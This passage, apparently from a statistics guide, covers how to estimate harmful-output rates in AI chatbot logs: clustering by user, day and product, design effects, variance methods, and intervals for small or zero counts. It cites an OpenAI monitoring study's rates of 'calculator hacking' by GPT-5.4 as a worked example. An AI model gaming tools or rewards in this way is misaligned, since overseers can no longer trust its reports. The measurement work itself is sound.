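where Wₕ is product h's share of all turns and P̂ₕ is its estimated rate.

Suppose five products have equal traffic and harmful-output rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 1%, and the company labels 20,000 random turns from each. The overall rate is 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. An analyst who treated the five products as clusters would get a standard error of about 0.16 points, eight times as large. Labelling more turns would barely reduce it, since nearly all of it comes from real differences between the products. The larger standard error would make sense only if the company had picked the five at random from a much larger number of products and wanted to know the rate across all of them.

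If the company samples only some products, the products are clusters, and there are usually too few for a reliable margin of error. With two products drawn out of five, the estimate of the variance between products comes from a single difference. The multiplier for a 95% interval would be 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, even if product rates followed a normal distribution. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) collects several rules of thumb for the number of clusters needed. One is 42 and another is 30 to 40. As few as 20 may be enough if the clusters are equal in size, but unequal clusters require more, and products usually have very unequal traffic. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), the clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters, sometimes much too small.

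Often the company has chosen products whose logs were easy to process instead of drawing products at random. The other products then had no chance of selection, so the sample can be used to estimate a rate only for the products it covers. Taking a small sample from every product avoids this problem.

API customers are numerous enough to serve as clusters. A company with 5,000 of them might draw 50 at random and always include the largest. The largest customer then becomes its own stratum, under the rule West gives for units selected with certainty. Within that stratum, the company draws conversations or turns first, so these are the primary sampling units. The company needs at least two primary sampling units in every stratum to estimate a variance, so one conversation from the largest customer would not be enough.

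### When the target is further use

The argument against adjusting a random sample for clustering applies only when the target is the log itself. Deciding whether to keep the same model in service has an analytic target, because the decision affects future outputs. Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) mentions a similar case, tests of wheat varieties, where the choice of variety affects future harvests.

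For the analytic target, the outcomes are random too. In the simplest model that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, each outcome includes a shock shared by its cluster and a shock of its own. If October happened again, both would take new values. Two turns that share a shock are therefore dependent even if the company samples turns at random.

Abadie and colleagues accept that someone who assumes random state effects has to cluster by state, even when the sample is a random sample of individuals. They object that researchers must then decide which groups share a shock, and that this choice is often hard to justify. The argument for accepting this difficulty is that a finite population changes over time. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) gives this as a basic reason for using a model, which allows a confidence interval for a fixed feature of the process that generates the data.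 McKenzie treats ordinary and clustered standard errors as measuring uncertainty about different quantities, and notes that conclusions about other points in time need larger standard errors than conclusions about the sample at hand.

For a random sample of turns, the difference between the two targets can be written as a sum:

variance around the process's rate = sampling variance around the log's rate + variance of the log's own rate around the process's rate.

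Labeling more turns reduces only the first term. The second depends on the number of independent groups in the log, which differs greatly between users and days. Suppose an October log has 10 million turns from 500,000 equally active users, 0.5% of the turns are harmful, and the company labels 100,000 random turns. The sampling standard error is then 0.022 percentage points.

- In the most extreme case of clustering by user, each user's turns are either all harmful or all harmless. The log's own rate would then vary around the process's rate with a standard error of 0.010 points, and the combined figure would be 0.024.
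- If users are independent but the underlying rate changes from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the log's own rate has a standard error of 0.1/√31 = 0.018. The combined figure is 0.029. Labelling a million turns instead of 100,000 would bring it down only to 0.019.

User-level dependence matters little in a sparse random sample from a log with many users. Abadie and colleagues observe more generally that ordinary and clustered standard errors are nearly equal when two sampled units rarely belong to the same cluster. Conditions shared by many users, such as a news event or a faulty update, matter much more because a month contains few of them. A few dominant customers could have a similar effect.

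Survey software does not automatically adjust its variance estimates for a superpopulation target. *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) shows that variance formulas with a finite population correction, such as 1 − n/N, are not appropriate for such a target. *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys* (Graubard and Korn, 2002) finds that standard design-based formulas can underestimate the variability around a superpopulation rate even when the sample is a tiny share of the population. For example, if a company samples four of its five products, the first-stage correction is 1 − 4/5, which removes most of the variance between products no matter how few turns the company labels from each.

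### Users, products, templates and days that cross

Prompt templates and days also form groups that cross with users and products. Thousands of users may copy the same template from a forum, and everyone active on a given day uses the system under the same conditions.

For October's rate, these links matter only if the company uses them to draw the sample. If it draws users and labels their turns in all products, the variance between users already includes any similarity between a user's turns in different products. If it draws users separately in each product, the same person may enter the sample twice, but the two selections are independent. Copied templates don't change the variance formula in either design. Clusters are crossed if the company draws 1,000 users and 10 of October's 31 days and labels those users' turns on those days, because two turns are then more likely to enter the sample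 together if they share a user or a day.

When the target is further use, the analyst has to allow for shared conditions whatever the design. *Multiway clustering* does this by including every pair of turns that has at least one group in common. For users and days, the estimate is

V = V(user) + V(day) − V(user and day).

The first term covers pairs of turns from the same user, and the second covers pairs from the same day. Pairs that share a user and a day appear in both terms, so the third term subtracts them once. If the three standard errors are 0.030, 0.028 and 0.024 percentage points, the two-way standard error is √(0.030² + 0.028² − 0.024²) = 0.033 percentage points.

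The method still assumes that turns are independent if they share neither a user nor a day. A template that spreads across users and days violates this assumption. The analyst can add templates as a third dimension, which increases the number of terms in the formula from three to seven, but must first identify which prompts are copies. A faulty update that lasts a week also makes the days in that week dependent. Clustering by week would account for most of that dependence but leave only four or five clusters in a month.

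MacKinnon and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. If clusters are too small, the intervals are too narrow, and the error gets worse as the sample grows within a fixed number of clusters. Clusters that are too large make the intervals unnecessarily long and, if there are few of them, unreliable. A common rule is to choose the level with the largest standard error. This is cautious for a model-based target, but when estimating a rate in the log from a random sample, it would repeat the error that Abadie and colleagues criticise.

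### What OpenAI's error bars cover

Williams and colleagues put error bars of one Bernoulli standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), on their misbehaviour rates for three models. This formula doesn't adjust for clustering by user, day or any other grouping. For GPT-5.4 they had about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. If they calculated the calculator-hacking rate of 35.2 per 100,000 from all of them, its standard error is 2.2 per 100,000. One standard error on each side gives about 68% confidence, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide, from 31 to 40 per 100,000.

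These error bars are adequate for the rate at which the graders flagged eligible ChatGPT traffic in those two weeks. The team drew turns uniformly, so similar turns from the same user do not invalidate the Bernoulli formula. The same reasoning applies to the team's forecasts, for which a new model answered messages from old conversations. The model's answers are partly random, but the formula also includes that randomness if the model answers each sampled message separately.

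The error bars are too narrow for the model's behaviour in later weeks if rates change over time. The team found variation within single deployments, which suggests that rates do change, but some of the weekly variation must be sampling noise. GPT-5.1's self-harm rate was 5.5 per 100,000, and the team had about 200,000 conversations from four weeks. Spread evenly, that is fewer than three cases a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

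An analyst can check whether weekly counts vary more than chance would explain. Suppose four weeks with 50,000 sampled turns each contain 20, 40, 10 and 30 harmful ones. The squared differences from the average of 25 add up to 500, and dividing by 25 gives 20. If the weeks differed only by chance, the result would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. The overall rate is 50 per 100,000, and the Bernoulli formula gives a 95% margin of about 10, which is right for the rate in those four weeks. Treating the weeks as four independent draws widens the margin to about 41, partly because the standard error is multiplied by 3.18 when there are only four draws. This wider margin is a rough guide to the long-run rate if conditions keep varying in the same way. The GPT-5.4 sample covers only two weeks, too few for this calculation to be useful.

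In a comparison of two models, the Bernoulli bars can show that the rates in two periods of traffic differed, but not that the new model caused the difference. A company that replaces one model with another for everyone assigns the model by period rather than by user. Abadie and colleagues advise clustering at the level of assignment even if the sample is random, which here leaves two clusters, one for each model. McKenzie mentions the same difficulty with studies that compare the two sides of a border. If the company instead assigned users at random to either model during the same weeks, each sampled user would be a cluster.

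## How much does clustering widen the margin of error?

Ten turns from one user usually give a company less information about its log than ten turns from ten users. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. The *effective sample size* is the number of labelled turns divided by the design effect. With a design effect of 3, 9,000 labelled turns give an estimate only as precise as 3,000 independent turns would, and the margin of error is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide. The loss arises when the company first samples users or other groups, or when it wants to estimate the rate in use beyond the log rather than in the log itself.

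### Several turns from each user

Suppose a company draws m users at random from a log where all users are equally active, and labels b random turns from each, so that n = mb. A randomly drawn turn has variance σ² = P(1 − P), where P is the prevalence. Two turns from the same drawn user have a correlation of ρ, the *intraclass correlation*. One user's b turns contain b(b − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of that user's number of harmful turns is

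bσ² + b(b − 1)ρσ² = bσ²[1 + (b − 1)ρ].

The company draws users independently, so their variances add up. Dividing by n² turns the variance of the total into the variance of the rate:

Var(P̂) = mbσ²[1 + (b − 1)ρ]/(mb)² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ].

Independent turns would have a variance of σ²/n, so the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between users. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can also be written in terms of q, the probability that a second random turn from a user is harmful, given that the first one was. The covariance of the two labels is Pq − P², and dividing by the variance, P(1 − P), gives ρ = (q − P)/(1 − P). If harm is rare, ρ is almost equal to q.

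In household surveys, ρ is usually small. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a UN handbook chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê, gives values near zero for age and sex and 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables. ρ can be high for something like access to a village clinic, which either everyone in a village has or nobody does.

Rare harms can be more like the clinic. Suppose 0.1% of users violate the rules in half their turns and nobody else ever does. The prevalence is 0.05%, but once a sampled turn turns out to be harmful, the next one from that user is harmful half the time, so ρ is about 0.5. Labelling five turns per user gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. For 10,000 turns from 2,000 users, the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.039 percentage points. Such a sample has a 14% chance of containing no harmful turn at all, compared with 0.7% for 10,000 independent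 turns. (Counts this small also need special intervals, which the next section covers.)

The prevalence alone doesn't determine ρ. If 5% of users violated the rules in 1% of their turns, the prevalence would again be 0.05%, but ρ would be about 0.01 and the design effect 1.04.

A company can estimate ρ from an earlier sample by solving the formula for ρ. In the previous section's example of 100 users with ten labelled turns each, the standard error was 0.46 points instead of 0.26, which is a design effect of 3.0, so ρ is about (3.0 − 1)/9 = 0.22. This estimate is very rough, because only three users had any harmful turns. Kalton and colleagues consider ρ more useful than the design effect for planning, because the design effect changes with the number of units per cluster. With three turns per user instead of ten, for example, the design effect would be about 1.4.

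The design effect is often smaller for a subset of turns. If only two of each user's ten labelled turns concern medicine, b is 2 for the rate among medical turns. At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1.5 for those turns and 5.5 for all turns. The formula tends to slightly understate the design effect for subsets, since real subsets are rarely spread evenly across clusters.

### Unequal users and unequal weights

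When the number of labelled turns varies between users, the average number understates the problem. Kalton and colleagues replace b with

b′ = Σbⱼ²/Σbⱼ,

where bⱼ is the number of labelled turns from user j. This is the average cluster size as seen from a turn rather than a user. In their example, five clusters supply 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households, and ρ is 0.05. The plain average of 20 gives a design effect of 1.95, while b′ is 26 and gives 2.25.

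The number of turns per user varies far more than that in chatbot logs. Suppose a company labels every turn from 100 sampled users, of whom 90 have 3 turns each and 10 have 300 each. The average is 33 turns, but b′ is 275. At ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 14.7, not the 2.6 that the average would give, so the 3,270 turns provide about as much precision as 220 independent ones.

Unequal weights add to the variance too. If the weights are unrelated to the outcome, a weighted average of independent turns has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². Dividing by σ²/n gives the factor named after the statistician Leslie Kish, who also coined the term "design effect":

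nΣwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)² = 1 + cv²,

where cv is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If a company labels 1,000 turns each from two products that have 80% and 20% of the traffic, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 and the factor is 1.36. The 2,000 turns are worth about 1,470.

Kish's factor can be misleading for rare harms because they are often related to the weights. In a sample of independently selected turns, each harmful turn in the log adds roughly its own weight to the variance of the estimated total. The design effect is therefore close to the average weight of the log's harmful turns, divided by N/n. Kish's factor uses the average weight of all turns in the log. In the earlier log of 1,000 conversations, where a sample takes one turn from each of 100 conversations, N/n is 68. The average weight is 373 for all turns and 460 for harmful ones, because harm is more common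 in long conversations, whose turns have larger weights. Kish's factor is 5.5, but the actual design effect is about 6.8. The design effect can also fall below 1 if harmful turns have small weights, while Kish's factor is always at least 1.

Survey planners account for weights and clusters together by multiplying the two factors. With a weighting factor of 1.36 and a clustering factor of 3, the design effect is 4.1, so 10,000 turns give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 2,450. Kish proposed the product on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, later derived it from a model with one variance for all units and one correlation within clusters. Under that model, the design effect is at most the product, provided that b is an average cluster size that takes the weights into account. It equals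 the product if all of a user's labelled turns have the same weight.

These formulas are better suited to planning a sample than to reporting a margin of error, which software can calculate directly from the data. A value of ρ taken from a multilevel model may need transforming to suit the sample design, and variation in cluster size can greatly change how much of the variance lies between clusters (Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, 2015, *Effects of Cluster Sizes on Variance Components in Two-stage Sampling*).

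### Drawing turns directly, and reasons to draw users

Labelling one turn per user sets b to 1 and removes the clustering term. But if every user has the same chance of selection, the turn from a user with 300 turns needs 100 times the weight of the turn from a user with 3. For the mix of 90 light and 10 heavy users above, Kish's factor is then 8.4. Drawing turns uniformly from the whole log avoids both problems, because the weights are equal and the design effect for the rate within that log is 1. Uniform sampling is normally the better choice for a company that only wants a rate per turn.

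Some questions still require a sample of users, such as what share of users had at least one harmful turn. A labeller may also need a user's other conversations to recognise misuse, for instance when someone splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces.

Another reason to sample users is to follow them over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled both conversations and users to study Microsoft's Bing Copilot. To describe all users together, they drew about 1,000 conversations a day for six months, 175,061 in total. They also drew 11,905 users, stratified by number of active days, and took all 812,650 of their conversations from the period. Copilot users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The daily samples alone could not have separated changes in individuals' behavior from changes in who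 was using Copilot.

The user sample had an average of 68 conversations per user. Even if ρ were 0.05 for some harmful property, the design effect would be at least 4.4, and the 812,650 conversations would estimate a rate per conversation no more precisely than about 186,000 independent ones. The smaller daily sample would be almost as precise. However, following the same users can improve precision when measuring change, because stable differences between users largely cancel out.

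If the company does draw users, the best number of turns to label per user depends on costs. In a simple cost model that Kalton and colleagues describe, it is

b = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ),

where C is the cost of adding a user divided by the cost of adding one more turn from a user already in the sample. In their household example, C is 16 because interviewers have to travel, and with ρ = 0.05 the best number is about 17. In a log, adding a user may cost no more than adding a turn. At C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the best number is 1. If the labeller has to read a long history before judging any turn, C could again be 16, and the best number would be 4.

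### How concentrated is real traffic?

Most public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. The only user identifier in it is a hashed IP address.

In WildChat, most addresses appear once, but a small minority supply much of the traffic. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts over 2.6 million users and nearly 4.7 million conversations. Nearly 95% of the users have a single conversation, so the other 5% or so supply nearly half of the total. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines 211,414 sessions that began with a request. Its 2,032 "core" users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days, created 28% of those sessions.

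Hicke and Tomlinson found conversations even more concentrated among a few addresses when they tried to remove shared networks from a version of WildChat. They excluded addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses (0.17% of the total), which held 677,000 conversations (21%). The remaining 1.83 million addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each.

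IP addresses are poor proxies for people. Someone who switches from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network gets a new address, while a university may put thousands of students behind one. Splitting a person across addresses hides some of the clustering, and merging people creates clusters that are too large. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore interpret their user-level results for WildChat with caution. WildChat's users are also unusual. Their tasks and topics resemble those of Copilot's most active users, and some of the traffic is automated prompts built from templates, so traffic on a mainstream chat app may not be concentrated to the same degree.

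Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows how much such repetition can affect a margin of error. The study tests whether a refusal makes users less likely to continue a conversation, by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Three of its samples, all conversations that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, illustrate the range. The 95% intervals are for the effect of a refusal, in percentage points.

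| Model | Conversations | Addresses | Conversations from repeat addresses | Interval without clustering | Clustered by address | Clustered by similar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (1106) | 36,410 | 4,483 | 92.9% | −14.6 to −12.2 | −19.7 to −7.1 | −18.3 to −8.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29,936 | 10,130 | 76% | +6.0 to +10.3 | −5.9 to +22.2 | +0.3 to +16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14,966 | 10,399 | 34% | −4.1 to −1.7 | −4.4 to −1.5 | −4.9 to −0.9 |

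The GPT-4-Turbo sample is the largest in the study, and clustering by address makes its interval about five times as wide. The biggest increase is for GPT-3.5-turbo, where the standard error grows by a factor of 6.55 and an apparently clear effect becomes indistinguishable from zero.

These figures are for a causal effect, so 6.55 is not a correction factor for harmful-output rates. Some conversations influence the causal estimate much more than others, and a harmful-output rate has its own intraclass correlation.

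The GPT-3.5-turbo result shows how much the largest clusters matter. Accounting for clustering makes the standard error 6.55 times as large, and so the variance about 43 times as large. The sample averages only three conversations per address, and if every address had exactly three, clustering could at most triple the variance. At least one address must therefore have supplied about 43 conversations or more.

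### Three ways to compute the variance

The previous section's standard error formula for sampled users uses *linearisation*, which replaces the ratio P̂ with a straight-line approximation and then measures how much users differ. Linearisation needs one pass through the data.

The *jackknife* leaves out one user at a time and recalculates the rate. If P̂₍ⱼ₎ is the rate without user j, the variance is

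(m − 1)/m × Σ(P̂₍ⱼ₎ − P̂)².

The *cluster bootstrap* draws m users with replacement from the m in the sample, keeps all the labelled turns of each, and recalculates the rate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the standard deviation of the rates estimates the standard error. In a stratified design, both methods have to work within strata. The bootstrap also needs rescaling when a stratum has few users, because with m users in the stratum, its variance for an average is only (m − 1)/m of what it should be. With two users in each stratum, the bootstrap would give half the correct variance.

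All three methods treat the user as the unit. In the example of 100 users with ten turns each, linearisation and the jackknife both give exactly 0.46 points, but they differ when users have unequal numbers of turns.

Suppose a company draws 101 users and labels all their turns. One user has 250 turns, 20 of them harmful. The other 100 have ten turns each, and five of those users have one harmful turn each. The rate is 25 in 1,250, or 2%. The formula for independent turns gives a standard error of 0.40 points, linearisation gives 1.22 and the jackknife gives 1.51. The jackknife figure is larger because leaving out the heavy user changes both the numerator and the denominator, which lowers the rate to 0.5%. MacKinnon and colleagues report that in simulations of regression models the jackknife usually gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious. They also recommend publishing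 the leave-one-out estimates. Here, readers could see from those estimates that three-quarters of the measured rate depends on one user.

The bootstrap estimates are also far from normally distributed because they fall into separate groups. About 37% of the repetitions miss the heavy user and give rates near 0.5%. Those that include this user once give about 2%, and those that include the user twice give about 3%. Adding and subtracting two standard errors therefore does not give a reliable 95% interval, whichever method is used to calculate the standard error.

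### When a few users dominate

Having many users doesn't solve this problem if one of them accounts for a substantial share of the turns. MacKinnon and colleagues expect the usual approximation to work well with, say, 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each. It fails if the largest cluster's share of the sample doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, study clusters whose sizes follow a power law, meaning that the share of clusters larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−a). If a is below 2, the variance of cluster sizes is infinite and conventional clustered standard errors fail. Even the jackknife may not help, because the estimate need not be approximately normal. In a US survey of 4,808 men grouped by state, they estimated a at 1.76. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) also finds that the normal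 approximation fails when some clusters are too large to ignore, and proposes standard errors that adjust for cluster size.

Chatbot use has a similar but not identical distribution. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of days Copilot users were active follows a power law with a cutoff, so extremely high values are rarer than under a pure power law. The cutoff keeps the variance finite, but a few users can still dominate a moderately sized sample, especially on an API.

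Sasaki and Wang propose giving large clusters less weight. Their model assumes that the same underlying relationship holds in every cluster. For a harmful-output rate, this would mean that heavy and light users have the same expected rate. If heavy users have a higher rate, reducing their weight pushes the estimate below the rate per turn. Labelling fewer of their turns doesn't help either, since each labelled turn then needs a larger weight.

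For the rate in the log, the better remedy is to change the sampling design so that each of the heaviest users is a separate stratum, as with the largest API customer in the previous section. The sample then always includes the heavy user in the example. For the rate in future use, some of the uncertainty remains, because nobody knows whether next month's traffic will include a similar user.

### When the user key is missing

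Companies often remove user identifiers before they give a sample to labellers or outside researchers. If the company sampled users first and then their turns, an analyst without those identifiers can't tell which turns came from the same user, so they can't calculate a valid margin of error.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, has no user identifiers, so Kireyev instead clustered its conversations by near-duplicate opening prompts. The last two columns of the table compare this method with clustering by address in WildChat, where both are possible. For GPT-3.5-turbo, clustering by prompt gives an interval only a little over half as wide as clustering by address, and the effect would still look significant. For GPT-4o, it gives a slightly wider interval. Clustering by prompt therefore captures some of the dependence, but it can't reliably replace user identifiers.

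A better solution is for the data holder to use the key to create *replicate weights* before removing it. These are extra columns of weights in the released data, each leaving out some of the users. The analyst calculates the rate with the main weights and again with each extra column, then combines the results with the jackknife formula.

In this small example file, the data holder has divided the sampled users into three random groups. For each replicate, the holder sets one group's weights to zero and multiplies the other two groups' weights by 3/2.

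| Turn | Harmful | Main weight | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Replicate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| B | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| C | No | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| D | No | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| E | Yes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| F | No | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

The main weights give a rate of 50%, and the replicate weights give 25%, 75% and 50%. The variance is 2/3 × (0.25² + 0.25² + 0²) = 0.083, so the standard error is 29 percentage points, compared with 20 under the formula for independent turns. The analyst can do this calculation without user identifiers.

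Replicate weights can reveal which turns came from the same user. If each column left out a single user, all the turns with a zero in that column would be that user's. Bootstrap weights have the same weakness, because the weights on a user's turns rise and fall together in every column. Leaving out random groups of users instead reduces the risk. With 5,000 sampled users in 50 groups, someone reading the columns could learn only that two turns came from the same group of 100 users. However, the variance estimate is less stable, so a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.01 instead of 1.96.

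The data holder also has to choose the grouping in advance. Replicates that leave out users let an analyst calculate a margin of error for a sample of users, but that margin doesn't reflect day-to-day changes in the rate. To account for those changes, the analyst needs either the dates or a second set of replicates that leaves out days.

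## What can be concluded when few or no violations are found?

A design effect corrects the width of a margin of error, but a sample with only a few harmful turns also needs an interval that is not symmetric around the estimate. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a company labels 10,000 independent turns and finds three harmful ones, the estimated rate is 0.03% and the interval runs from −0.004% to 0.064%. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, call such negative values perverse. If the company finds no harmful turns, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, even though the true rate could be higher.

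The symmetric interval also misses the true rate too often. At a true rate of 35 per 100,000, like that of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, a sample of 10,000 turns contains 3.5 cases on average, and the interval contains the true rate in only 86% of such samples. Nearly all the misses come from samples with one case or none, where the whole interval is below the true rate. The standard error is calculated from the estimated rate, so a sample with too few cases also gives too small a margin of error.

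The symmetric interval works if the sample contains enough violations. *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, by Ashley, Lee and Barden, reproduces the statistician William Cochran's rule that the interval needs about 80 violations when the rate is very low. At a rate of 35 per 100,000 turns, finding that many takes a sample of about 230,000 turns.

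### Exact limits for small counts

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, works directly with binomial probabilities. For x harmful turns out of n, its 95% limits answer two questions. The upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing x harmful turns or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of containing x or more. Software calculates both from the beta distribution:

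lower limit = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

If three of 10,000 turns are harmful, the estimated rate is 30 per 100,000, with an interval of 6 to 88. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

With independent turns from a large log, this interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples. It is often wider than necessary, and in the calculator-hacking example it contains the true rate 99% of the time. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, prefer narrower alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimated rate. For three violations in 10,000 turns, the Wilson interval is 10 to 88 per 100,000. Its upper limit, which matters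 most for a safety claim, is practically the same as that of the wider interval.

### No harmful turns at all

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent turns are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

When a sample of n turns contains no violations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. This is called the *rule of three*. After 10,000 turns without a violation, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval leaves 2.5% instead of 5% above its upper limit, so that limit is about 3.7/n.

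A clean sample has to be very large to rule out a very rare harm. Showing that a rate is below 1 per 100,000 takes 300,000 clean turns. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, and showing that the rate is lower than that would take 30 million clean conversations. They suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely, which the next section covers.

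The paper also needs a nonzero rate for every category because it compares rates by dividing one by another. It therefore estimates the rate for K cases in N turns as (K + ½)/(N + 1), a method called Jeffreys smoothing. With no cases in 700,000 turns, the smoothed rate is 0.07 per 100,000. This is not an upper limit, which under the rule of three is six times as high, at 0.43 per 100,000.

Unequal weights need a different version of the rule. If the company selects turns independently, the upper limit on the number of harmful turns in the log is three times the largest weight. Suppose a log has 9.5 million turns from a chat app and 500,000 from a coding tool, and the company labels 5,000 from each without finding harm. The chat turns have the larger weight, 1,900, so the limit is 5,700 harmful turns, or 0.057% of the log. Applying 3/n to the 10,000 labelled turns would give 0.03%, which is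 too low if the harm occurs mainly in the chat app.

### A few cases in a sample of users

The binomial calculation assumes independent turns, so it doesn't suit a sample in which the company drew users first. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed keeping the Clopper–Pearson formulas but replacing n with an effective sample size. Their method, usually called the Korn–Graubard interval, takes three steps.

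1. Calculate the weighted rate P̂ and its variance from the differences between users.
2. Calculate the effective sample size n* = P̂(1 − P̂)/Var(P̂) × (t₁/t₂)². Here t₁ and t₂ are the 97.5% points of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and with d, where d is the number of primary sampling units minus the number of strata. The last factor allows for the variance estimate being less reliable when there are few users.
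3. Put n* and x* = n*P̂ into the Clopper–Pearson formulas, without rounding.

In the earlier example of 100 users with ten labelled turns each, seven of the 1,000 turns were harmful and the standard error was 0.46 percentage points. This gives an effective sample size of 328 and an effective count of 2.3 harmful turns.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Symmetric, with the standard error based on users | −0.2% to 1.6% |
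| Clopper–Pearson, treating the turns as independent | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Korn–Graubard | 0.1% to 2.3% |

Ashley and colleagues, statisticians at the US Government Accountability Office, describe how the agency uses the method in its audits. The agency always uses binomial limits when an estimated proportion is below 5%. It also caps n* at n, because a variance estimate that is too small by chance would otherwise make the interval too narrow.

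Even so, the Korn–Graubard interval is less dependable than Clopper–Pearson is for independent turns. Franco and colleagues simulated samples of clusters and found that every interval they tested contained the true rate too rarely when they estimated the design effect from the sample in the simple way. They attribute this mainly to uncertainty about the effective sample size. A sample that misses the worst users will often underestimate both the rate and the design effect. Coverage improved when they instead calculated the design effect from a model with a single intraclass correlation, ρ, for all strata. The model is too simple to be realistic, but its estimates vary less from sample to sample. However, Franco and colleagues excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their results do not cover samples without cases.

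### No cases in a sample of users

If none of the sampled users has a harmful turn, there are no differences between users to measure. Both P̂(1 − P̂) and the estimated variance are zero, so n* is zero divided by zero. A common convention is to set n* equal to n, which treats the turns as independent. The documentation for *svyciprop*, a function in the survey package for the statistics program R, warns that none of its methods work in this case.

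Ashley and colleagues quote a counterexample that Korn and Graubard gave against their own method. The population is divided into clusters of 100 units. Every unit is positive in 10% of the clusters, and no unit is positive in the rest. A random sample of ten whole clusters has a 35% chance of containing no positive units. When that happens, the convention treats the 1,000 sampled units as independent and gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%. Using the number of clusters, ten, as the sample size would give a limit of 26%.

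The analyst must therefore get the design effect from outside the sample. The choice makes a large difference, for example in a violation-free sample of 10,000 turns, ten from each of 1,000 equally active users.

| Assumption about turns from the same user | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| ρ = 0.05 | 1.45 | 6,900 | 0.043% |
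| ρ = 0.5 | 5.5 | 1,800 | 0.16% |
| All alike (ρ = 1) | 10 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

The first row is correct if the company drew turns directly from the whole log, but risky if it drew users first. The last row is safe however the harm is spread among users, because the chance that a sampled user has at least one harmful turn among the ten cannot be lower than the rate per turn. An upper limit on that chance is therefore also an upper limit on the rate. If a limit of 0.30% is low enough for the decision, the company does not need to borrow information from elsewhere.

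The middle rows require a value from another sample, such as last month's or one for a more common harm. Health researchers often do this when planning a study. *Social support and ideal cardiovascular health in urban Jamaica* used a design effect of 2.6 from an earlier national survey, which reduced its 841 participants to an effective sample size of 324. If the number of units per cluster differs between the two samples, the analyst should take ρ from the other sample rather than the design effect.

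A borrowed value of ρ can be wrong. *Prevalence of post-traumatic symptomatology and anxiety*, a survey of care home workers in Northern Italy, assumed a ρ of 0.05 based on other studies and later measured 0.08. With ten turns per user, that difference would raise the design effect only from 1.45 to 1.72. Borrowing is riskier for harmful outputs because two equally common harms can have very different values of ρ, as the previous section showed. For example, the ρ for a model error that affects users at random would be a poor guide to the ρ for deliberate misuse by a few people.

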